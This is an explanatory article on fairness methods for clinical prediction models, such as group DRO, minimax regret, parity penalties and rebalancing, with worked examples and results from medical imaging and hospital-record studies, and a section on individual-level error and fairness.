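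Error doesn't necessarily rise more for the smaller group. In simulations with 15 inputs and 30 observations from each group, Fallah and colleagues found a larger increase in error for the group whose inputs varied more. When the inputs varied equally but one group had 50 observations and the other 30, error rose by about the same amount in both. Since the groups share a model, data from either one improve it for both. The fitted models also tended toward the middle of the front, so extreme weights produced more moderate models than intended.

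Their main results are for linear regression with squared error, but they find the same mechanisms in an approximate analysis of logistic regression. If a team with a fixed budget for data collection already knows how the inputs are distributed in each group, they suggest collecting more outcomes from groups whose weights are larger and whose outcomes are noisier. If it doesn't, and the best models for the two groups differ greatly, they suggest moving toward equal numbers of outcomes from each group.

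### The intensive-care experiment

Martinez and colleagues found a much larger trade-off when they predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They trained a neural network on statistics about the 10,000 most frequent words in notes from the first 48 hours of each stay, with the Brier score as its loss.

| Training | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 19.0% |
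| Equal weight on each group | 79.4% | 66.8% |
| Worst-group objective | 76.2% | 72.6% |

Results improved greatly for the worst-off group while overall performance fell by 13 percentage points, but no doctor could have known at prediction time which patients belonged to that group, because membership depended on whether the patient died. The eight groups combined age (under or over 55), ethnicity (white or non-white) and outcome (survived or died). The worst-off group under standard training was non-white patients over 55 who died, about 1.8% of the sample.

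Martinez and colleagues included the outcome because standard training had a high loss for patients who died. Accuracy here means that the predicted risk was on the correct side of 50%, so it equals the true positive rate among patients who died and one minus the false positive rate among survivors. Only about 11% of patients died, and when deaths are that rare, a good model will predict a risk above 50% for few patients. Much of the standard model's "unfairness" is therefore expected when accurate predictions of a rare outcome are judged at that threshold.

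Grouping by outcome also guarantees a conflict. A patient who will die and a patient who will survive can have the same record, and no model can give one of them 100% and the other 0%. Raising the weight on deaths raises the predicted risk for both. The model with equal weights on all eight groups shows how far this goes, since four of the groups consist of patients who died and half of the total weight is therefore on deaths. If 10% of patients die, giving deaths half the weight multiplies every patient's odds of death by 0.9/0.1 = 9:

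| True risk | Predicted risk with equal outcome weights |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 79% |

A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 1, or a predicted risk of 50%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, but the predicted percentages no longer match their true risks. The worst-group objective sets its own weights, so its distortion may differ from the table's, but it goes in the same direction. In the experiment, the largest group was white patients over 55 who survived, who made up 57% of the sample. Their Brier score rose from about 0.05 to 0.34, using a version of the score that gives values twice as large as the one used here.

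Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this distortion in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, using data from 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 20% of them. They balanced the training data by discarding benign cases, duplicating malignant ones, or creating synthetic malignant ones. Because 19.2% of the training cases were malignant, balancing should multiply the predicted odds of malignancy by 4.2. On new patients, the models trained on balanced data overstated the odds by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5.

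The balanced models were no better at ranking patients by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of women, one with a malignant tumour and one with a benign one, every model gave the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour about 79% to 80% of the time. Balancing raised the true positive rate at a threshold of 50% from about 30% to around 70%. But van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results by keeping the original model and lowering the threshold to 19.2%, which left the predicted risks accurate. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, on deaths after cardiac surgery, cites two other studies in which such corrections led to overestimated risks, and one in which a mix of resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths.

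The intensive-care result is therefore weak evidence about fairness between ethnic or age groups. Singh and colleagues point out that Martinez and colleagues reported only minor gains except where the groups were defined using the outcome. For example, when logistic regression was used to predict income, predictions were worse for men than for women, and the worst-group objective raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0%.

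Defining groups by outcome can still be reasonable when the model has to choose a category and some mistakes are much worse than others. Martinez and colleagues also classified images of seven kinds of skin lesion, treating each diagnosis as a group. The worst-group objective raised accuracy for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from 44% to 68%, but lowered it for ordinary moles from 94% to 64%. A clinic might accept that trade-off, but it could instead keep accurate probabilities and use a lower threshold for melanoma.

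### Comparing each group with its own best

Several proposals try to protect the other patients while still focusing on the worst-off group. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* adds the whole cohort as an extra group so that training also maintains the overall fit. If every patient belongs to one of the other groups, this cannot change the exact solution, because the cohort's error is an average of the group errors and can never exceed the highest of them. The extra group may still help if training stops early, since some weight then stays on every patient.

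A more effective change is to subtract each group's noise floor before comparing groups. A group's regret is its error minus the lowest error any available model achieves for it, and minimax regret chooses the model with the lowest maximum regret. In the two-group example, this model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, and both groups have a regret of 0.01. Group B no longer gets all the weight just because its outcomes are harder to predict.

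*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which noise leads to a poor choice under the worst-group objective. One data source always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. A single estimate of both means must be either 0.3 or 0.6. The worst-group objective favors 0.6, even though it is above both means, because its error on the noisy source is slightly lower (0.26 instead of 0.29). Minimax regret favors 0.3. Regret here is the extra error on a source compared with the better of the two estimates for that source, and the highest regret is 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6.

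To compute regret, a team first trains a separate model for each group and records its error. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) describes subtracting these errors from the group errors as a simple modification of group DRO. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) also contrasts this approach with group DRO, which subtracts nothing. Regret is misestimated when a separate model's recorded error differs from the group's true minimum error. With 50 patients from B, the best-fitting single prediction has a training error that is on average 0.004 below B's true minimum, which overstates B's regret by the same amount. Models with more inputs overfit more, which increases this bias.

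Minimax regret can also select the worse model. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has errors of 0.50 and 0.90 for the two groups, and a second has errors of, say, 0.51 and 0.40. Almost anyone would choose the second. But if a third model, useless for the second group, has zero error for the first group, then the first group's regret is 0.50 under the first model and 0.51 under the second, and minimax regret selects the first. An unrealistically low value for one group's lowest error, perhaps from overfitting, can therefore greatly increase another group's error.

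Regret also counts a 0.01 reduction in error equally in every group, even if one group has far more to gain from the available features. For this reason, optimizing for regret left white workers in the North Dakota income data worse off than the baseline, and Han and colleagues compare relative improvement instead. They examined 400 combinations of US state, feature and grouping by race or sex, and in 73% of them one group's possible improvement was at least 25% larger than the other's.

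They prove that if the baseline is an available model, their criterion gives no group a higher error than the baseline does. Minimax regret does not guarantee this. With two groups, their criterion is also the only one that satisfies four conditions from bargaining theory. One is that rescaling a group's error doesn't change which model is chosen. Another is that adding more models can't hurt a group, as long as the baseline and the other group's best achievable error stay the same.

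The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. The two-group example gives three different answers for three baselines:

| Baseline prediction for everyone | Chosen prediction | Error for A | Error for B | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | 0.0904 | 0.2424 | 0% |
| 0% | 15% | 0.0925 | 0.2325 | 75% |
| 50% | 23% | 0.1078 | 0.2144 | 89% |

For yes-or-no outcomes, Han and colleagues suggest the overall incidence as the natural baseline. Here that is 12%, and the criterion changes nothing, because any move away from 12% would make one group worse off than the baseline. A model with useful inputs could improve on the baseline for both groups. But the criterion guarantees only that no group does worse than the baseline, so if the baseline is a crude average, a group can still lose much of the accuracy it had under standard training.

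The criterion also requires that improvement is possible for every group. When a group's possible improvement is close to zero, small errors in estimating it change the fraction a lot, and Han and colleagues' statistical guarantee becomes weak. They leave open how to compute the solution efficiently for many groups, and their theory doesn't cover neural networks large enough to memorise their training data.

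Both criteria take each group's lowest achievable error as given. This is reasonable when that error is high because the disease is unpredictable, but harder to defend when the group's records are incomplete, as with the poorly documented family histories of Black patients. A model could then have zero regret for a group even though its predictions for that group are poor, and the team would have no indication that better records would help those patients more than any reweighting.

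## What happened when these methods were tried on patient data?

In most tests on patient data, carefully tuned standard training did about as well for the worst-off group as methods designed to help that group. Parity penalties often made predictions worse for every group. Many of the exceptions were improvements in calibration, and the same method can help on one dataset and do harm on another.

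Many of these studies measure performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk, so a model that predicts twice the true risk for every patient can still have a high AUC.

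### The 2026 benchmark on skin images

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) compared standard training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets. They were looking for "fairness without harm", meaning a smaller gap between groups with no group worse off than under standard training. Two of the datasets are medical. HAM10000 has about 10,000 images of skin lesions, grouped by whether the patient is younger or older. Fitz17k has about 17,000 images of skin conditions, grouped by whether the skin is lighter or darker. In both, the model has to recognise malignancy, which is present in about 14% of images.

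For a strong baseline, they trained standard models with many different settings, without using the groups in training. They then picked the model whose results for the two groups came closest to the best result any of these models had reached for each group.

| Method | HAM10000, all | HAM10000, worst group | Fitz17k, all | Fitz17k, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.4% | 84.7% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
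| Group DRO (worst-group objective) | 87.7% | 84.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| MCDP (penalty for group differences) | 83.0% | 80.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| Bias Mimicking (resampling) | 89.5% | 86.5% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| RandAugment (random changes to images) | 89.1% | 84.7% | 91.3% | 90.2% |

The figures are AUCs averaged over five runs. Group DRO was slightly worse than standard training on HAM10000 and slightly better on Fitz17k. MCDP had the lowest AUC on HAM10000 and the highest on Fitz17k. Of the 13 alternatives, 3 raised the worst-off group's AUC on HAM10000 and 12 did on Fitz17k, though some gains were tiny. Both datasets contain skin images and have similar rates of malignancy, so a team could hardly have predicted this difference.

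RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images, was the only method that met the no-harm condition on all seven datasets, even though it wasn't designed for fairness. On HAM10000, the worst-off group gained nothing from it, and the gap between the groups grew from 4.1 to 5.0 percentage points. A team that wants equal performance would consider this a step backwards, although it would be acceptable to a team that only wants to avoid harm.

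The other methods often failed on new data. Tan and colleagues found that a method called DFR improved results for both groups on all seven datasets when they tested it on the validation data, which they had also used to choose between models. On separate test data, it improved results for both groups on only two datasets. Group DRO gave worse results for both groups on five of the seven test sets.

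They also tested models trained on huge collections of images and text but not on the specific task. Two that match images with captions, CLIP and BLIP-2, had AUCs of 52% and 39% on HAM10000, no better than guessing. The larger vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, didn't provide the calibrated probabilities needed for an AUC, so there are no medical results for them. On the other five datasets, larger models were often more accurate but not reliably fairer. The largest version of LLaVA had a higher average accuracy than the smallest (71% versus 68%) but also a larger average gap between groups (7.3 points versus 3.9). These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

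### Stroke risk in new states

A model is usually meant for patients who differ somewhat from those it was trained on. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) studied this situation in *FairSelect*, using data from 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. They used patients from six US states to develop models that predict stroke within two years, then tested the models on later patients from five other states. Black patients made up 9% of the development group and 28% of the test group, and the stroke rates were 7% and 15% respectively.

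Researchers tried 12 mitigations on seven types of model. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single mitigation reduced the gap in true and false positive rates between subgroups defined by race and gender. On average, the gap grew by 7 percentage points and AUC fell by about 1 point. When they combined mitigations, 26.2% of the combinations reduced the gap, but the average gap grew by 16 points and AUC fell by about 5.

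A few combinations worked well. For a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, reweighting the data and balancing the groups cut the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points and lowered AUC by about 1 point. But this was among the best of many combinations, so it might do less well on new patients. The type of model made a larger difference. Without mitigation, the random forest and another tree-based model, XGBoost, had the same AUC of 82.4%, but the gap was 6 points for the random forest and 50 for XGBoost.

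Souligne and colleagues got better results on synthetic data, where they built a known defect into each dataset and applied the mitigation meant for it. Single methods reduced the gap by 1.75 points on average, with almost no loss of AUC. This suggests the methods can work as designed, but teams working with real records often don't know which defect the records have, or face several together.

Two other recent studies also found mixed results. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tested three mitigations on models that predict whether patients stay in drug treatment for opioid addiction. All three brought the fairness measures closer to equality, but with a trade-off in error rates. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), performance fell on average across three datasets after mitigation,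 but hardly at all for patients with atrial fibrillation.

### Worst-group training on hospital records

The most detailed earlier test of worst-group training is *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, from 2022. It covers five prediction tasks. Three predict death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, and readmission within 30 days, using records from 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. The other two predict death among intensive-care patients, 21,139 in one database and 30,680 in the other.

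The baseline was standard training on all patients together. The alternatives were a separate model for each group, balanced training in which every group appears equally often, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of group DRO. The team repeated the comparison with patients grouped by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

With few exceptions, no alternative beat standard training, either overall or for any group. For readmission, there were no improvements at all. For deaths at Stanford, the clearest gains were in calibration:

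- Balanced training reduced the average calibration error for Black patients by 0.35 percentage points, from 0.65.
- Separate models reduced it by 0.30 points for patients aged 18 to 29, from 0.63, and by 0.27 points for those aged 30 to 44.
- Group DRO reduced it by 0.37 points for patients aged 75 to 89, from 0.68.

These numbers are small, but the risks were small too. Only 0.69% of the youngest patients died, so an average error of 0.63 percentage points was almost as large as the risk. The estimates are uncertain. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.05 to 0.89 points.

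When the groups were defined by age, group DRO made predictions worse for younger patients on all three measures: AUC, calibration and log-loss. This is because the team mainly used log-loss to decide who was worst off, and log-loss, like the Brier score, rises with incidence up to 50%. A model that knows only a group's incidence *p*, and gives every member that risk, has an expected log-loss of

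−*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

The third column of this table shows the formula's results for the Stanford death rates, and the last column shows the standard model's AUC.

| Age | Died in hospital | Log-loss from incidence alone | AUC of standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.69% | 0.041 | 73% |
| 30–44 | 0.61% | 0.037 | 89% |
| 45–54 | 1.79% | 0.090 | 82% |
| 55–64 | 2.51% | 0.117 | 82% |
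| 65–74 | 2.91% | 0.132 | 79% |
| 75–89 | 4.08% | 0.170 | 73% |

The oldest patients' baseline log-loss, before accounting for prediction quality, is about four times that of the youngest. In the results, the groups' losses followed the order of their death rates with few exceptions. The order of their AUCs was quite different, with the youngest and oldest tied for the lowest. A team that trains for the group with the highest loss is therefore mostly training for the group with the highest death rate, even if another group's predictions have more room for improvement.

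One of the five versions of group DRO corrects for this by subtracting the log-loss due to incidence before comparing the groups. It harmed younger patients the least, as expected if incidence was the problem. The version that used AUC to find the worst-off group harmed them the most, possibly because AUC is hard to estimate when few patients die. The test data contained only about 40 deaths among patients under 30, and the confidence interval for their AUC ran from 64% to 80%.

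The overall result fits the theorem of Singh and colleagues, under which a flexible model that can identify each patient's group needs no special training for the worst-off group. The Stanford models were mostly neural networks, and their inputs included age, sex, race and ethnicity. The result may therefore apply less to simple equations or small cohorts, where worst-group training could help more.

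### What parity penalties cost

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) measured the trade-offs of pushing models toward parity. They used data from 198,644 patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million in an insurance database and 26,170 in intensive care. For each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute, they added a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss and gradually increased its weight. The penalties targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds.

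Penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds reduced performance within every group, with few exceptions, and the loss grew with the weight of the penalty. They usually worsened calibration too. Sometimes the penalty failed to reduce the violation it targeted. In models predicting readmission at Stanford, the strongest penalty for unequal opportunity between men and women increased the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

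Demographic parity had more varied effects, and in one case it helped the group with the worst predictions. The standard model for readmission had an AUC of 66% for Black patients, 71% for White patients and 78% for Asian patients. With a fairly strong penalty, the AUC for Black patients rose to 69%, so parity does not always mean levelling down. When Pfohl and colleagues applied the penalties to differences between age groups in the same task, the demographic parity penalty changed AUC little, while the equal opportunity penalty reduced it sharply in every group. They note that their penalties may exaggerate the drawbacks, and that methods which impose parity as a constraint might do better.

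Chest X-rays gave a similar result. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods on two large collections of X-rays, with groups by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. The models had to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture, or an X-ray with no abnormality. With a heavy enough penalty, three methods made the true and false positive rates nearly equal across ethnic groups, but AUC fell substantially and calibration got worse for all of them. Any gain in the true positive rate came with a higher false positive rate.

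Methods that aim to help the worst-off group avoided most of this damage but didn't help much. None was significantly better than balanced training on any measure, and two that don't use group labels seemed to do worse. Balanced training did sometimes improve on standard training, especially in AUC.

The outcome labels, which a computer program had produced from radiologists' written reports, were a larger problem. A radiologist on the team checked 1,200 reports that the program had classified as normal and agreed with the classification in only 64.1% of cases. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for patients aged 18 to 40, the same order as the models' AUCs. The models may therefore have looked worse for the oldest patients partly because those patients' labels were less accurate. If so, giving these patients more weight in training could also make the models learn more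 of the program's mistakes.

### Choosing a model instead of changing its training

*MEDFAIR* (2022) extended the comparison to ten medical image datasets, from skin photographs to brain scans. The smallest had 110 scans and the largest about 371,000 images. Its developers trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms, including standard training, balanced sampling and group DRO. None of the other ten algorithms was significantly better than standard training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. This was also true when they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another from a different hospital or type of scanner.

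They did find an easier way to help the worst-off group. Every project produces many candidate models, with different settings or amounts of training, and a team normally keeps the one with the best overall result. They instead kept the candidate on the Pareto front with the highest worst-group AUC. Among three ways of choosing a standard model, this one had an average rank of about 1.5 for worst-group AUC, compared with about 2.5 for the usual method. The difference was statistically significant, and overall AUC did not fall significantly.

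This result may not carry over to hospital records. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, using worst-group AUC to choose among models that predict deaths at Stanford raised the overall AUC by about 0.7 points, but it did not improve the worst group's AUC and it made overall calibration worse. Choosing between models is still easier to justify than retraining them, because a team can compare the candidates it already has and keep the usual one if the alternative is no better.

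The tests in *MEDFAIR* compare the ranks of 11 algorithms across a limited number of datasets, so they can miss modest improvements, and a method that wasn't significantly better may still be somewhat better. SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUC, but its advantage over standard training wasn't significant. It averages a network's parameters over many points in training and doesn't use group information. It can widen the gap between groups while improving predictions for all of them.

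### Emergency admissions

The best evidence in favour of mitigation comes from emergency departments. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients would need a hospital bed, so that staff could start looking for one early. They used data from 160,016 visits to a general hospital in Boston and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital.

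The researchers mainly asked how to define the groups. Most mitigations treat race and gender separately, which they call marginal debiasing. A model can then perform well for Black patients as a whole and for women as a whole but badly for Black women. Intersectional debiasing uses combined groups, such as Black women. They tested both approaches with two methods. One adjusts a finished model's predictions until they are close to the observed rates in every group and at every level of risk. The other trains a model to reduce the false negative rate, the share of admitted patients the model missed, in the group where it is highest, while keeping overall accuracy high.

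Compared with marginal debiasing, the intersectional version reduced calibration error in the subgroups by an additional 5.7% to 11.1% and false negative rates by an additional 4.5%. These are relative reductions, so a false negative rate of 30% would fall by about another 1.4 percentage points. Overall AUC hardly changed.

The calibration result is convincing because there is little reason to expect a trade-off. If a model overstates the risk of one subgroup by a fifth, reducing those predictions makes them more accurate, and nobody else's predictions have to change. The correction is noisier for small subgroups, so the team ignored subgroups that made up less than 0.1% of patients.

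The lower false negative rates are harder to interpret. A model can miss fewer admissions by flagging more patients, but this also produces more false alarms and might lead staff to reserve beds that nobody needs. AUC doesn't measure this because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The training method also aimed for overall accuracy, which limits false alarms but doesn't rule out an increase in some groups.

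### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The gains at Stanford and in the emergency departments were mainly in calibration, which developers can often correct group by group. Most of the negative results concern AUC, which improves only when a model ranks patients better, and that usually requires more informative data. Studies that use calibration as their measure of fairness are therefore more likely to report success than those that use worst-group AUC.

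Which group appears worse off can depend on the measure. In the chest X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, the standard model mistakenly classified sick Black patients as healthy more often than sick White patients, but it also correctly identified healthy Black patients more often than healthy White patients. AUC and calibration did not differ significantly between the two groups. A recent review, *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness measures in 42 publications. Only 19 of the measures were developed specifically for health care, and the field relies heavily on measures that depend on a threshold.

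A new mitigation can also look better than it is if researchers tune it carefully but run standard training with default settings. Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters, affected both accuracy and the gap between groups. When they tuned standard training as carefully as the specialised methods in their benchmark, most of those methods lost their advantage.

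This may help explain why individual studies report success more often than benchmarks do. In *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to November 2022, most of them about racial or ethnic bias. About 85% reported that their mitigation worked, three reported that it didn't, and two saw no effect. But each study used its own definition of success, and none asked patients or other stakeholders how large an improvement would matter. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since researchers are less likely to publish a mitigation that failed. The benchmarks can have similar problems, but they compare many methods under the same conditions and report the failures too.

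Small groups make all of these comparisons noisy, so choosing the best-scoring of many models partly selects for luck. The difference between DFR's validation and test results is an example.

### From better predictions to patients

Almost all of this evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers train models on some patients' old records and check the predictions for others. None of the 35 studies in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues tested a mitigation in a real clinical setting. *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, a study of COVID-19 diagnosis in England, went further than most by using prospective and external validation on emergency admissions to four NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. To reduce bias, the researchers trained the model so that a second network could not predict a patient's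 ethnicity or hospital from the model's output. But even this kind of validation tests only how well a model predicts, not whether it improves patients' care.

Wrongly recorded outcomes are a problem for these studies too, and they may not show up in measured error. The X-ray team found the problem with its labels only because a radiologist read the reports, and few of the larger comparisons included such a check.

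All 35 studies in the review measured fairness between groups, and none measured individual fairness. A mitigation that improved a group's predictions on average could therefore have made them much worse for some members, and these studies would not have detected it.

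## Which individual patients lose when a group's average improves?

A mitigation that changes a patient's predicted risk makes the prediction worse if the patient's actual risk is closer to the old prediction than to the new one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for every member of group B, but 17% of them go on to have the outcome. The developers correct the model so that it predicts 17% for everyone in B. The model is now perfectly calibrated for the group, but its prediction is worse for every member whose actual risk is below 13.5%, the midpoint between 10% and 17%.

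In the table, 80% of the group are older people with a risk of 20%, and the rest are younger people with a risk of 5%. The errors are expected Brier scores.

| Members of B | True risk | Error at 10% | Error at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older (80%) | 20% | 0.1700 | 0.1609 |
| Younger (20%) | 5% | 0.0500 | 0.0619 |
| Whole group | 17% | 0.1460 | 0.1411 |

The group's error falls, but the error for its younger members rises by almost a quarter. Their predictions were five percentage points too high and are now twelve. Adding age to the model would fix this, but the same thing can happen in any group whose members differ in characteristics the model doesn't use.

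### Estimating individual error

The example depends on knowing each patient's true risk. In practice, a team sees only whether each patient has the outcome, and either result could occur with a true risk of 5%, 20% or 50%. A single outcome can even make a wrong prediction score better than the correct one. If a patient with a true risk of 20% has a heart attack, the correct prediction gets a Brier score of 0.64 and a prediction of 50% gets 0.25, where lower is better.

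Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that individual risks don't exist, because every patient belongs to countless subgroups with different rates of the outcome. Individual error can therefore be defined only relative to the information in a patient's record. If a doctor adds a test result, the patient's risk changes, and the error may change too.

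The most direct way to estimate individual error is to compare predictions with outcomes in finer subgroups. If a model predicted a 20% risk for each of 100 similar patients and 35 had the outcome, it probably understates the risk for patients like them. But with 100 patients and a true risk of 20%, the observed rate has a standard error of four percentage points, and reducing it to one point takes 1,600 patients. Patients in a narrower subgroup resemble the individual more closely, but there are fewer of them.

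Another approach is to train the model many times and see how much one patient's prediction changes. If two versions give the same patient risks of 10% and 40%, at least one of them is off by 15 points or more, whatever the true risk is. Agreement between versions is weaker evidence, since they could all make the same mistake.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, combined repeated training with simulation, in which the researchers choose the true risks themselves. They trained each type of model 100 times and measured the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of a patient's predictions. For simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the average widths in percentage points were:

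| What changed between versions | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| New sample of 500 training patients | 26 | 49 |
| New sample of 5,000 training patients | 8 | 15 |
| Only the random seed, same 500 patients | 0 | 14 |

With new samples of 500, the two types of model had almost the same average accuracy, 73.4% and 73.0%. Miller and Blume describe the effects of the random seed and new training data as comparable. In this table, the seed's effect is less than a third as large, but it could still move a patient's predicted risk by 14 points for no medical reason. The simulated data came from a logistic model, which probably favoured logistic regression.

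They also measured how often two versions of a model put a patient on different sides of a decision threshold. In data on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, the neural network's predictions varied most for high-risk patients. Those patients' predicted risks were far above the threshold of about 7%, so much of the variation did not move them across it.

Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying much more than the training sample, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample changed, and each sample had 10,000 patients, the 95% range of a patient's predicted risk averaged 4 percentage points. When the type of model, the handling of measurements and the hospital changed too, it averaged 39 points. For the average patient, 11% of the models put the risk on the opposite side of the 10% threshold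 from the majority. The figure was 12% with samples of 400, so more data would not have solved the problem. Yet the average AUC stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

Barreñada and colleagues still think such models are worth using if they lead to better decisions across a population. They want doctors to treat the score as one input to a conversation with the patient. A fairness mitigation is also a modelling choice, so if a patient's predicted risk changes by five points after it, retraining alone might have produced the same change. To find out, a team has to train the model several times with the mitigation and several times without it, then compare the two sets of predictions.

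### The sleep apnoea case

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) give a clear example of hidden losses in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They trained a logistic regression to screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and then trained it again with age group and sex as extra inputs. Error here is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were wrong.

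| Group | People | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by one point, but it rose for women over 60 and men under 30. These groups are small, so the increases amount to about three more wrong predictions among the women and one or two among the men. These errors were measured on the training data, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report that the effect appears on test data too. In their main experiments, which first rebalanced the data, adding age and sex raised test error by one point overall and by 9.6 points for the group that lost most.

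Including group membership as an input removes the conflict between groups only if the model is flexible enough to use it, and this one wasn't. It added one adjustment for each age group to one for sex, with no separate adjustment for older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme example in which all 25 young men and all 25 older women have a condition, and none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. A model that ignores age and sex predicts "no" for everyone and makes 50 mistakes. A model with separate adjustments for age and sex assigns higher risk to being young and to being female, so it predicts "yes" for everyone except the older men. It makes only 24 mistakes, but they are all on the young women, whom the first model classified correctly.

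### Similar patients, similar predictions

A team can find such losses only if it checks the right subgroup. Individual fairness is an attempt to do without groups. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. They assume a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between any two people and require

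*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

where *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities with which person *x* gets each possible decision, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. If two patients are at a distance of 0.1, their chances of a statin recommendation can differ by at most ten percentage points.

A model that treats everyone identically always satisfies the requirement that similar people be treated similarly, so Dwork and colleagues look for the model with the lowest loss among those that satisfy it. An ordinary decision threshold usually violates this requirement. With a cut-off of 5%, a patient with a predicted risk of 4.9% has no chance of the recommendation, and a patient at 5.1% is certain to get it. Partly because of this, their models can randomise, which lets the probability of a recommendation rise gradually with risk. But randomising also means that two nearly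 identical patients can get different decisions by chance.

Choosing the distance is the difficult part. Dwork and colleagues call access to it one of the most challenging aspects of their framework and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could set it in public. They mention a cardiology project that looked for similar patients using heart scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports, but it did not supply the distance they needed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Fairness under Uncertainty*, give an example from predicting critical illness in COVID-19 patients. A ten-year difference in age matters little between patients under 25 and a great deal between patients over 65, so a distance that counts every year equally would not work. They compare rankings instead, so that the patients most similar to a given patient should also have the most similar predicted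 risks. This removes the need to calibrate the distance, but someone still has to decide which patients are most similar. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests asking experts to score a small sample of pairs for similarity. According to the review *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, the lack of an appropriate measure often limits the use of individual fairness in practice.

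One natural choice is to call two patients similar when their risks are similar. Individual fairness then follows from low individual error. If no prediction is off by more than two points, two patients with the same risk can't get predictions more than four points apart. But a team can't observe those risks, so it still has to estimate them.

The choice of distance also determines whether group-specific thresholds are unfair to individuals. PREVENT-ASCVD predicted about 1.5 times the observed risk for Korean adults in one Californian health system. Suppose this held at every score and the equation were accurate for everyone else. A hospital could then raise the 5% statin threshold to 7.5% for Korean patients. A Korean and a non-Korean patient with the same recorded inputs and a score of 6% would get different recommendations, which violates individual fairness if similarity depends on those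 inputs. If similarity depends on actual risk, the single threshold is unfair, because it recommends a statin to a Korean patient with an actual risk of 4% but not to a non-Korean patient with the same risk. Thresholds that equalise true positive rates are harder to defend this way, because if the scores are already accurate in both groups, different cut-offs treat patients with the same risk differently.

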